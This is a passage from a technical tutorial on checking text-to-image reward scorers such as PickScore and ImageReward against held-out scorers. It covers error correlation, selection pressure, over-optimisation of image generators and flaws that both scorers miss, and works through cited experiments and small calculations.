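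Afrin and Shihab also show why a small gap between two scores can be a bad sign. Suppose both scorers have error variance $\sigma^2$ and error correlation $\rho_E$. The average squared distance of the two scores from their mean is $\sigma^2(1-\rho_E)/2$, and the error variance of that mean is $\sigma^2(1+\rho_E)/2$. These add up to $\sigma^2$, so when one falls, the other rises by the same amount. As $\rho_E$ rises from 0 to 0.8, the average squared distance falls from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $0.1\sigma^2$, which makes the scorers look more reliable, but the error variance of their mean rises from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $0.9\sigma^2$.

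### What a third scorer adds

If the errors are independent, the agreement rate between A and B has a convenient form:

$$2r_{AB}-1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

A third scorer C, with accuracy $c$, gives two more equations like this one, so there are three equations for three accuracies. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves a single unknown:

$$2a-1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2r_{AB}-1)(2r_{AC}-1)}{2r_{BC}-1}}$$

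Suppose A and B agree on 56% of pairs, A and C on 60%, and B and C on 57.5%. For these agreement rates $r$, the values of $2r-1$ are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.15. Then $2a-1 = \sqrt{0.12 \times 0.20/0.15} = 0.4$, so A's accuracy $a$ is 70%. The same calculation gives 65% for B and 75% for C, without any human judgements. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this solution to combine noisy sources of labels for training data.

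A square root can be positive or negative, so accuracies of 30%, 35% and 25% would produce the same three agreement rates. The researcher therefore has to assume, as in the first premise, that the scorers are better than chance. The method also needs a lot of data, because the agreement rates are close to 50%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for A's accuracy is about seven points either way. With 10,000 pairs, which is practical when computers do all the scoring, it is about two.

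The idea comes from medicine, where the true diagnosis is often unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated individual observers' error rates without knowing the true diagnoses. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each patient's true state, estimates the observers' error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, reviewed this and related methods and stated their underlying assumption that observers' errors are independent of each other given the patient's true state.

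Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each test's error rates must be the same in both populations, and the tests' errors must again be independent. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, which seem closely related. The estimated shares of missed cases, 3.4% and 3.1%, were still close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed.

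For image scorers, the two populations could be two contests between generators, one lopsided and one close. The scorers' error rates would have to be the same in both contests, which is doubtful because accuracy varies so much with the generator.

If the scorers' errors are not independent, the three-scorer formula can rank the scorers in the wrong order. Suppose the true accuracies of A, B and C are still 70%, 65% and 75%, but the errors of A and B have a covariance of 0.05. A and B now agree on 66% of pairs instead of 56%, and the other two agreement rates stay the same. The formula then gives 83% for A, 74% for B and 65% for C, which ranks C last although it is the most accurate. Walter and Irwig warned of this effect. They considered errors more likely to be positively correlated than negatively, since clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. In their example,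 three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The method gave estimated miss rates of 36% for the second radiologist and about 24% and 25% for the other two. They pointed out that the second radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, or that the other two may have shared errors.

With three scorers, a researcher can't check whether their errors are independent, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly. Four scorers produce six agreement rates for four accuracies, which leaves two to check whether independence is plausible. Even that check can miss an error that all four share. If every scorer mostly follows how vivid an image is, the method will correctly estimate how well each one detects vividness, and the researcher will mistake the results for accuracy in predicting human preference. Kohli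 tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on the panel of language models, and neither recovered more than 11% of the loss caused by correlated errors.

### Three explanations for a disagreement

Suppose the prompt is "cat in red moccasins". One image is a storybook painting in which the cat wears four red moccasins but has a slightly misshapen paw. The other is a flawless photograph of a cat in brown moccasins. PickScore gives the painting 21.6 and the photograph 21.2, while ImageReward gives them 0.3 and 0.8, so PickScore ranks the painting higher and ImageReward ranks the photograph higher. The scorers may disagree because one of them is wrong, because the difference between the images is too small to matter, or because they measure different things.

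To find out which is correct, a researcher could show the pair to two panels of 100 people. One panel picks the image it likes better, as PickScore's users did. The other follows ImageReward's manual. The explanations predict different results, for example:

| Explanation | Free choice: votes for the painting | Manual: votes for the painting |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward is wrong | 74 | 71 |
| The difference is too small to matter | 52 | 49 |
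| The scorers answer different questions | 70 | 31 |

Each count has a margin of error of up to ten votes. In the first row, both panels prefer the painting, so ImageReward is wrong even by the standard of its own manual. It may have penalised the paw too heavily or failed to detect the colour of the moccasins. To find out which, the researcher could edit one feature at a time and score the image again. If both panels had preferred the photograph, PickScore would be wrong instead.

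In the second row, people are almost evenly split, so neither scorer has made a serious mistake. Close pairs like this should account for many disagreements. As a rough model, suppose each scorer's error in comparing two images is normally distributed and independent of the other's. If people like both images equally, the scorers disagree half the time. If the true difference is one standard deviation of the error, they disagree 27% of the time, and if it is two, 4%. The scores in the second row also suggest a close pair. PickScore's difference of 0.4 implies only a 60% chance that people choose the painting, and ImageReward's difference of 0.5 implies only a 62% chance that they choose the photograph. Wu and colleagues found that two people agree on only about two thirds of ImageReward's test pairs, which suggests that close pairs are common there.

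In the third row, both scorers are right. People choosing freely forgive the paw because they like the painting, while annotators following the manual must put well-formed bodies first unless the other image clearly matches the prompt better. The annotators in this row evidently did not think brown moccasins were a serious enough mismatch to make an exception.

Psychologists have long had to separate this explanation from plain error. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. They required that different methods of measuring the same trait agree (*convergent validity*) and that a measure correlate less with measures of other traits (*discriminant validity*). In one of their examples, pupils' ratings of another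 child's courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have measured the pupils' general opinion of the child more than courtesy.

A researcher can apply both requirements to scorers, using many images for each prompt. If PickScore and ImageReward both measure overall preference, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with a prompt-following checklist or an aesthetic predictor that doesn't take the prompt as input. If ImageReward correlates more strongly with the checklist than with PickScore, many of the disagreements between the two scorers probably arise because they measure different things. If both requirements hold, the disagreements are more likely to come from scoring errors or from images of nearly equal quality.

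Whether a difference in criteria counts as an error depends on what the evaluation is for. Campbell and Fiske noted that one researcher's unwanted method effect can be the trait another wants to measure. ImageReward's strictness about the cat's paw is an error if a company wants to predict which images its app's users will pick, but correct if it wants images that pass a quality inspection based on the manual.

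## Using one scorer to check what the other has selected or trained

The accuracies and agreement rates so far apply to images that neither scorer helped to choose. But researchers usually want a scorer so they can act on its scores, for example by keeping the highest-scoring of 64 images or training a generator to raise its average score. *Selection pressure* is how strongly someone has chosen images, or trained a generator, for a high score. It changes what the score means, because an image can score highly by being good or by being overrated, and keeping the highest-scoring image favours both.

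### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a generator makes 64 images for "cat in red moccasins" and a researcher keeps the one that scorer A scores highest. As before, A's score is human preference plus an error, $s_A = h + E_A$. Let $h$ and $E_A$ be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores on average about $2.34 \times 1.41 = 3.31$ more than the mean image.

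Only part of this gain is real. If $X$ is any other normally distributed measure of the same images, its expected gain is

$$\text{gain in } X = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X, s_A)}{\operatorname{Var}(s_A)} \times \text{gain in } s_A$$

Human preference has a covariance of 1 with A's score, and A's score has a variance of 2, so people's liking for the image rises by half of 3.31, or 1.66. The other half of the rise in A's score is A's error.

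A *held-out scorer*, B, has no part in choosing or training what it evaluates. Its score is $s_B = h + E_B$, where $E_B$ also has variance 1. If B's errors are independent of A's, B is as likely to underrate the winner as to overrate it, so its score rises by 1.66 on average, the same as human preference. If the two errors have a covariance of 0.5, B's score rises by $(1+0.5)/2 \times 3.31$, or 2.49, which overstates the gain in human preference by half.

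| Images per prompt | Gain in A's score | Gain in human preference | Gain in B's score, independent errors | Gain in B's score, error covariance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.49 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

B does not have to be as accurate as A. If its error variance were 4 instead of 1, its score would still rise by 1.66 on average, but the researcher would need about two and a half times as many prompts to measure the rise equally well. B's independence from A matters more than its accuracy for this check, although accuracy matters more for picking a good image.

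In this model, A's score overstates the improvement, but human preference still rises at half the rate of the score, however many images the generator makes. *Over-optimisation*, also called reward hacking, means pushing a score up while human preference stalls or falls. It requires a different kind of error. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows the cat in garish neon colours, which people dislike and A overrates enormously. About 6% of batches of 64 images contain a neon cat, so picking the highest-scoring image from each batch selects one for at most about 6% of prompts. Training is more dangerous, because a generator rewarded for neon cats can learn to produce them every time.

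Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, draw the same contrast. When they chose images from the generator FLUX.1-dev by aesthetic score, CLIP similarity fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, because every selected image was one the generator would make anyway. Clark and colleagues had found that heavy training on either score collapsed a generator's output into a single high-scoring style.

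### The held-out protocol

A researcher with two scorers can run the check as follows.

1. Decide in advance which scorer will guide the work (A) and which will only judge the result (B). Set aside test prompts that training will not use.
2. Generate ordinary images for the test prompts. Record both average scores, and how much each score varies among images for the same prompt.
3. Choose images or train the generator with A alone, without letting B's scores influence any decision.
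4. Do this at several strengths, such as the best of 4, 16 and 64 images, or several stages of training.
5. Score the results with both scorers, and divide each gain by that scorer's standard deviation from step 2.
6. Plot B's gain against A's.

In the example, both scores have the same standard deviation, so the plot is a straight line with a slope of 0.5. A line that flattens or turns down as the pressure grows is a sign of over-optimisation. A straight line is encouraging, but its slope is not enough to work out the real gain. A slope of 0.75 could mean that the errors have a covariance of 0.5, in which case the gain on B is larger than the real improvement. It could also mean that both scorers are better, with independent errors of variance 1/3, in which case three quarters of A's gain is real.

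In this model, B's score can fall only if its errors are so negatively correlated with A's that they outweigh the preference the two scorers share. That is unlikely when both are meant to predict the same preference, so a clear fall deserves investigation, though it does not prove that the images got worse. When Yuan and colleagues trained BrushNet on PickScore's choices, its HPSv2 score fell while its GPT-4 rating rose.

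### People's verdict on the chosen images

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well PickScore chooses images. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 images with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 by combining five random seeds with 20 templates. One template left the prompt unchanged, while others added phrases such as "award-winning". People preferred PickScore's choice to a random image made with the unchanged prompt in 71.4% of comparisons.

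This is a real improvement, but it may reflect the templates more than the seeds. PickScore's choice beat a random image from the full set of 100 even more often, 82.0% of the time, so the added phrases seem to have made the average image worse. The 100 images also came from only five seeds, so they were much less varied than 100 independent images would be.

The team also compared pairs of images using a scorer that had chosen neither. For 68.5% of prompts, PickScore's choice had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP-H's choice. For 90.5%, it had a higher CLIP-H score than the aesthetic predictor's choice. The scorers were held out, but the baselines were weak, since there is little reason to expect CLIP-H to choose the most beautiful image or an aesthetic predictor to choose the one that best matches the prompt. Comparing PickScore's choice with an ordinary image would have better tested whether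 PickScore improved both aesthetics and prompt matching.

The best-of-64 experiment by Xu and colleagues, used earlier to estimate the correlation between the scorers' errors, also shows how well ImageReward's scores predict people's preferences. ImageReward's loss turns a score difference into a probability, so the average gain in ImageReward score over ordinary images roughly predicts how often people should prefer the chosen image. The third scorer in the table, HPS, is the predecessor of HPSv2.

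| Who chose the best of 64 | Average ImageReward | Win rate predicted from the gain | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary image) | 0.11 | – | – |
| HPS | 0.63 | 63% | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 65% | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 77% | 73.3% |

ImageReward's scores overstated the appeal only of the images it had selected. They ranked the other two sets in the same order as people did. The pattern was the same with a second set of prompts.

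The simple model doesn't explain why the predictions for HPS and PickScore are too low. This is probably because PickScore measures some good qualities that ImageReward does not. Choosing images by PickScore also improves those qualities, and people notice, but ImageReward's score does not reflect the improvement. A held-out score can therefore understate a real gain as well as overstate it. The predictions are rough, because converting an average score difference is not the same as averaging the converted differences.

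### Choosing from newer generators

Later experiments used better generators and more images, but mostly relied on other scorers instead of people. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts with Infinity-2B and found that the best score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Every doubling therefore adds about the same amount to the score. Their separate test with an aesthetic predictor suggests that these increases may not reflect anything people would like.

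| Images per prompt | Aesthetic score (used to choose) | CLIP similarity (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The aesthetic score and the two held-out scores had already diverged at 54 images, the smallest number tested above one. With more images, the aesthetic score kept rising while the held-out scores stayed almost flat. This is unsurprising because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt.

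When ImageReward was used to select images, its own score rose from 0.94 to 1.52 with 390 images, while CLIP similarity went from 0.71 to 0.72 and the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 6.11. Neither held-out measure is a model of preference, so selection may still have improved things that both ignore, such as whether a cat has the right number of legs. A small change in a held-out score is more informative when that scorer is meant to predict the same preference as the one used for selection.

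Ma and colleagues used a broader judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to grade images from 0 to 100 on five aspects, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality. Ordinary FLUX.1-dev images averaged 84.3. Choosing the best of about 96 by aesthetic score raised the average to 86.0, even though CLIP similarity fell, and choosing by ImageReward raised it to 87.1. They call choosing for a scorer's biases *verifier hacking*, but on this evidence even a narrow scorer usually did more good than harm, at least when it was used only to choose among finished images.

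Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report the largest apparent gain. Their method, *Flash-BoN*, makes many drafts using little compute and finishes only the most promising. When the same scorer both chose and evaluated images from the generator Wan 2.1 1.3B, scores improved by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. The researchers suspect that ImageReward is unusually prone to over-optimisation.

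The percentages are poor evidence for this because a scorer's zero point is arbitrary. The ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22, an increase of 270%, but adding 5 to every score would make the same rise an increase of 17%.

The cross-checks in the same paper are more convincing. The ImageReward score rose to only about 0.65 when HPSv3 selected the images and about 0.59 when VQAScore did. These increases are 36% and 29% of the increase when ImageReward selected the images itself. In that case, the score jumped to 1.22 after the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat for the rest of the five minutes allowed per prompt. Rawal and colleagues think ImageReward quickly finds a narrow kind of image that it scores highly and then stops distinguishing between candidates. They also saw its selections drift towards one style whatever the prompt. In the Infinity-2B experiment, however,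 ImageReward scores were still rising slowly between 54 and 390 images.

### Checking a trained generator

Repeatedly training a generator on one scorer's choices can make people like its images less. Xu and colleagues tested a method called RAFT. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, then trained on the image ImageReward scored highest for each prompt. After one round, people preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 49.9% of the time. That figure fell to 30.9% after two rounds and 21.0% after three. On a second set of prompts, it fell from 42.3% to 26.2%.

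The experiment had no control in which the generator trained on randomly chosen images of its own, so ImageReward's errors may not fully explain why the human evaluation results fell between the first and second rounds. A generator that learns repeatedly from its own output can lose quality for other reasons, and Xu and colleagues cite the limited quality of the generated images as one cause.

Gentler training did much better. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, adjusts the generator directly to raise a score, while still training it on ordinary captioned images to keep it from changing too much. A generator trained with ReFL on ImageReward won 58.4% of human comparisons with the original, and one trained on PickScore won 56.9%. Their ImageReward scores were 0.61 and 0.46, a much smaller gap than in the best-of-64 experiment, so optimising for ImageReward seems to have inflated its score less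 here.

However, ImageReward overestimated the other generators when used as a held-out check. The gains in its score predicted win rates of about 59% for the generators trained on PickScore and on HPS, but the actual rates were 56.9% and 52.9%. The generator trained on HPS had a slightly higher ImageReward score than the one trained on PickScore, despite its lower win rate. In the best-of-64 experiment, the same kind of prediction had been too low. One explanation is that training moved the images further than choosing among finished images could, in a direction that several scorers overrate.

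In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made held-out checks a standard measurement for training, which they called *cross-reward generalisation*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one scorer and plotted a different scorer's average score against the first scorer's. They used ImageReward to check the aesthetic predictor, PickScore to check HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check PickScore. They treated a falling or slowly rising curve as over-optimisation.

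Plotting the held-out score against the training score is better than comparing generators after the same number of training steps, because it shows each method's held-out score at the same training score. After equal steps, a slow method may seem to avoid over-optimisation only because it has raised the training score less. In one set of experiments, updating the generator 100 times per round instead of twice made an existing method learn faster but also made over-optimisation worse.

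This check also works when the training target isn't a preference model. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on image pairs in which the preferred image rendered the requested text more accurately. They kept HPSv3 out of the training and used it to evaluate the result. The table gives scores at two guidance scales for the original generator and for three training methods.

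| Training method | Text accuracy, scale 2.0 | HPSv3, scale 2.0 | Text accuracy, scale 4.5 | HPSv3, scale 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 5.38 | 0.59 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.93 | 7.18 | 0.70 | 6.83 |
| Training on preferred images only | 0.67 | 8.98 | 0.74 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.84 | 7.29 | 0.87 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation, improved the text at a guidance scale of 4.5 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 8.68 to 6.83. Its loss falls when the generator reconstructs the preferred image better or the rejected image worse. There is no natural limit to how much worse, so the generator can drift away from the images it was originally good at making. Han and colleagues propose ThermoDPO, which adds a penalty that keeps the reconstruction of the preferred image accurate. People who compared images for 30 prompts generally preferred the look of ThermoDPO's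 images to that of the other methods' images.

A researcher who tested only at a scale of 2.0 would have missed the damage, because FlowDPO raised the HPSv3 score there from 5.38 to 7.18. But the original generator scored 8.68 at the higher scale, so anyone who wanted a high HPSv3 score would run it at that scale. The fair baseline is the original generator at its best setting, and FlowDPO's images score below that at both scales.

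The number of denoising steps matters for the same reason. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a generator built to work in very few steps made blurrier images after standard training on PickScore than before. A held-out check should run the generator at the settings people will use.

### Where the two curves part

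Results from the start and end of training do not show when the held-out score began to fall. Han and colleagues come closest to showing this, in a toy problem where they could check every output. The generator had to produce points on a curved surface, preferably on its two hills. The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely FlowDPO keeps to the original generator, so lowering $\beta$ increases the selection pressure.

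| $\beta$ | Points in the preferred areas | Points on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 88% |
| 100 | 43% | 88% |
| 10 | 77% | 3% |
| 1 | 92% | 0% |

Between $\beta = 100$ and $\beta = 10$, the share of points in the preferred areas almost doubled, and nearly all the points left the surface. At $\beta = 1$, the generator had a nearly perfect score but produced no valid outputs. This is the same failure as the neon cat, but here it can be measured exactly. The table shows that damage can set in abruptly, so a researcher who checks only two widely spaced stages of training can miss the last good one.

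The point at which the scores diverge depends on the scorer, the generator and the training method, so there is no general threshold. The scores diverged within 54 images for the aesthetic predictor and between the first and second rounds for RAFT. In Yuan and colleagues' inpainting experiment, GPT-4's ratings fell only in the later stages of training on HPSv2's choices, while the held-out PickScore and ImageReward scores kept rising. A held-out scorer can locate the point of divergence only if it does not share the error that causes it.

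### How a researcher can lose the check

Researchers probably compromise a held-out scorer most often by using it to make a small decision. Suppose training with A produces 20 saved versions of a generator, or *checkpoints*, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest average score from B. If all 20 are equally good and each average has a random error of 0.1, the chosen checkpoint will appear about 0.19 better than it is. Scoring it again on new prompts removes this error. But if some checkpoints make more vivid images and B overrates vividness, the researcher will tend to choose one of those, and its score from B will still be too high on new prompts, however many images are scored.

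Using B once to choose among 20 checkpoints does limited harm, since the checkpoints usually differ much less than 64 random images do. Repeated use is more dangerous, because someone who spends months adjusting learning rates, templates and guidance scales until B's score improves has in effect trained on B. If B's score has to determine when training stops, a third scorer or a group of people should evaluate the result.

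A generator's user may also overlook that it was trained on the same data as the scorer. Ma and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion XL that its developers had trained on the votes in Pick-a-Pic, without using any scorer. Its average PickScore was 22.54, compared with 22.39 for the original. PickScore was not a fully independent check on this version, even though it took no part in the training, because it had learned from the same votes. Any quirk of those voters could have shaped both the generator and the scorer, and so raised the score. Ma and colleagues then chose among this version's images using a combination of scorers that included PickScore. The average rose to 23.54, but PickScore could no longer serve as a check because it had helped select the images.

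Scorers vary in how much they have in common. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP-H, so two of the three pairs in the 2024 cross-reward test were easier tests than they appeared. HPSv3 has a different backbone, but its training data includes comparisons from both Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the usual backbones by building a scorer from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The scorer was trained on about 800,000 comparisons from HPSv3's dataset, so using it to check HPSv3 changes the backbone but not the source of the human choices. Using it to score images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself would be questionable, because it might miss flaws that the generator doesn't recognise either, though this is speculation.

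A benchmark can also rely on a model related to the scorer being tested. T2I-CompBench tests whether images follow detailed prompts, and it checks colours, shapes and textures with a question-answering version of BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on. When Riise and colleagues chose the best of 195 images, ImageReward's choices scored 0.02 higher on each of these three properties than those of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision. On spatial relations, which the benchmark checks with a different model, LLaVA-OneVision's choices scored higher, at 0.36 to 0.27. A lead of 0.02 from a related judge is weak evidence that ImageReward is good at colours and textures, though its correlations with human ratings suggest that it may be.

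### Averaging the scores or keeping one back

The drawback of holding out B is that the researcher chooses images without using its information about what people like. The table shows the size of this loss in the best-of-64 example by comparing choosing by A alone with choosing by the average of A and B.

| Error covariance | How the researcher chooses | Gain in A's score | Gain in B's score | Gain in human preference |
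|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | By A, with B held out | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 0 | By the average of A and B | 2.87 | 2.87 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | By A, with B held out | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | By the average of A and B | 3.10 | 3.10 | 1.77 |

Using the average of both scores instead of one scorer alone increases the gain in human preference over an ordinary image by 15% if the scorers' errors are independent, and by 7% if they share errors. But it leaves the researcher without a separate scorer to check the result. Both scores rise by 2.87 when the real gain is 1.91, and their agreement makes the inflated figure look reliable.

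When someone chooses by the average of several scores, a rise in every score is not evidence of quality. Suppose three scorers are unrelated to each other and to human preference. Choosing by the average of their standardised scores would still raise each score by about 58% of the gain from choosing by that score alone, since $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$.

Ma and colleagues combined the aesthetic predictor, CLIP similarity and ImageReward by average rank. The three scores rose 46%, 55% and 72% as much as they had when each scorer was used alone. Riise and colleagues did the same with Infinity-2B and got 42%, 44% and 59%. Three unrelated scorers would produce similar numbers, so these results alone are not enough to conclude that the combination worked.

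Ma and colleagues anticipated this problem and used Gemini as a neutral judge. It gave images chosen by the combination an average grade of 88.2, compared with 87.1 for those chosen by ImageReward alone and 84.3 for ordinary images. Gemini's grades are not human preferences, but they provide independent evidence that the other three scores no longer could.

Combining scorers did not help with every task, and on T2I-CompBench ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which shifts selection towards attractive images when the benchmark tests only whether images follow the prompt. The shared use of BLIP may have contributed to ImageReward's lead on colours, shapes and textures, but ImageReward also scored higher on spatial relations, by 0.315 to 0.304.

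Someone who wants good pictures for a website, and will never publish a score, should average the two scorers. Someone who wants to claim that a new training method works should reserve one scorer for evaluation, because a credible evaluation matters more than a slightly better generator. The case for reserving a scorer is stronger when training a generator than when choosing images. Averaging has a modest benefit in both cases, but training can exploit a scorer's errors much further, so an independent check is more valuable.

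With a third scorer, C, a researcher can choose by the average of A and B and still have a held-out check. If C's errors are independent of theirs, its score rises by 1.91, the same as human preference. Rawal and colleagues took a related approach, choosing images with a general vision-language model that was not one of their three evaluation scorers, so all three remained held out. Its choices raised the three scores by between 6% and 14%, which is much more credible than a 270% gain.

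A researcher with only two scorers can select images with A during development, measure the gain with B, and average the two scores only to select the final images. If the scorers' errors are independent, the gain measured with B is a cautious estimate of the final gain, because selecting by the average should work somewhat better than selecting by A alone. This estimate does not apply to a generator trained on both scorers, because it can produce images that training on either one alone would not have led to, and the earlier measurement does not cover those images.

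## When both scorers miss the same flaw

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of flaw that neither scorer penalises, so comparing their scores can't reveal it. Suppose people dislike a fifth leg on a cat, but the extra leg doesn't change either score. The scorers then agree or disagree about the image exactly as they would if the cat had four legs.

A flaw that both scorers miss can also distort the evaluation of a whole generator. Suppose training improves its images by 0.5 units overall, apart from one flaw: the share of images with a five-legged cat rises from 5% to 30%. If people consider an image 2 units worse when the cat has an extra leg, the flaw lowers average quality by $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ and cancels the improvement. Both scores still rise by 0.5 because neither scorer detects the extra leg, and a plot of the held-out score against the training score shows no sign of the problem.

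### Four ways of training Janus-Pro

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found what looks like a blind spot of this kind. They trained copies of Janus-Pro, a generator from the company DeepSeek, on four different rewards:

- HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things the prompt names
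- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked eight measures along the way, including PickScore.

Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores, and the metrics for that run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved the match with the prompt but lowered the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

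A researcher who had held out PickScore would therefore have had a warning that the gains were narrow. But a flat score does not show what is wrong with the images. Some problems depended on the reward. HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and the other two single rewards led to plain scenes built around one object. Distorted and duplicated objects, however, appeared under all four rewards. Examples include misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a "systematic blind spot" in current rewards.

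The further claim that the generator exploits the blind spot is harder to establish. When GPT-4o graded the smaller version of Janus-Pro for realism, the untrained generator got 0.36 and the four trained ones got between 0.41 and 0.48. At that size, training seems to have left the malformed objects in place without making the images less realistic overall. The larger version gives better evidence of harm. Training it on HPSv2 lowered the realism grade from 0.55 to 0.47 and raised the aesthetics grade from 0.55 to 0.65.

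### A test with clean and flawed images

Hong and colleagues tested the scorers directly on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. A scorer earned a point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
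|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (built for the purpose) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

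The table does not include PickScore. HPSv2 is the most similar model in it, but the two give high scores to such different images that HPSv2's result is only weak evidence of what PickScore's would be.

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing. Perhaps these two gave busier images higher scores, and the flawed images tended to be busier because a crowded scene gives a generator more to get wrong.

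The low figures for Grounding DINO and ORM have a different cause. Grounding DINO rarely scored the flawed image higher. It gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. The ties make sense because its task is to detect a bear, which it can do whether or not the bear has a human body.

### What ImageReward's 68% is worth

ImageReward is clearly better than chance at this, probably because its annotators were instructed in their manual to mark down malformed bodies. A pair of scorers that includes ImageReward therefore has only a partial blind spot, but 68% is too low to rely on.

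If the score differences within pairs are normally distributed, an accuracy of 68% means that the clean image leads by an average of 0.47 standard deviations of those differences, or about 0.66 standard deviations of single-image scores. If training raises the share of flawed images by 25 percentage points, the average ImageReward score falls by only $0.25 \times 0.66 \approx 0.17$ standard deviations. A small improvement in anything else that ImageReward rewards would hide this drop.

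ImageReward could still help compare two generators that differ mainly in how often they deform objects, because even a small difference shows up across thousands of images. It is a poor filter for individual images, since it scored the flawed image higher in nearly a third of the pairs.

Requiring PickScore to agree with ImageReward might not help much. If PickScore did as badly as HPSv2 on these images and its errors were independent of ImageReward's, then when both scorers chose the same image, it would be the clean one 71% of the time, three percentage points better than ImageReward alone.

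### Bare images that score too well

Both scorers may also undervalue detail that the prompt did not request. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* took 800 short prompts and had language models expand each one with details of style, texture and lighting. Six generators made images from both versions. For all six, the images from the expanded prompts had lower average ImageReward and PickScore scores, while their average aesthetic scores were 0.20 to 0.41 higher.

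The paper's explanation starts from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. It splits the information in an image $v$ into a part shared with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and a remainder $I(v|t)$ that the text doesn't mention. It then approximates the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Extra detail appears only in the denominator, so it lowers the score. Take a prompt with 10 units of information. A weak generator captures 4 of them and adds 12 others, for a score of $4/\sqrt{10 \times 16} = 0.32$. A better one captures 8 and also adds 12, which gives 0.57. A third captures 9 and adds 31 units of light, texture and background. Its image shows the most of what the user asked for, but it scores 0.45, lower than the second.

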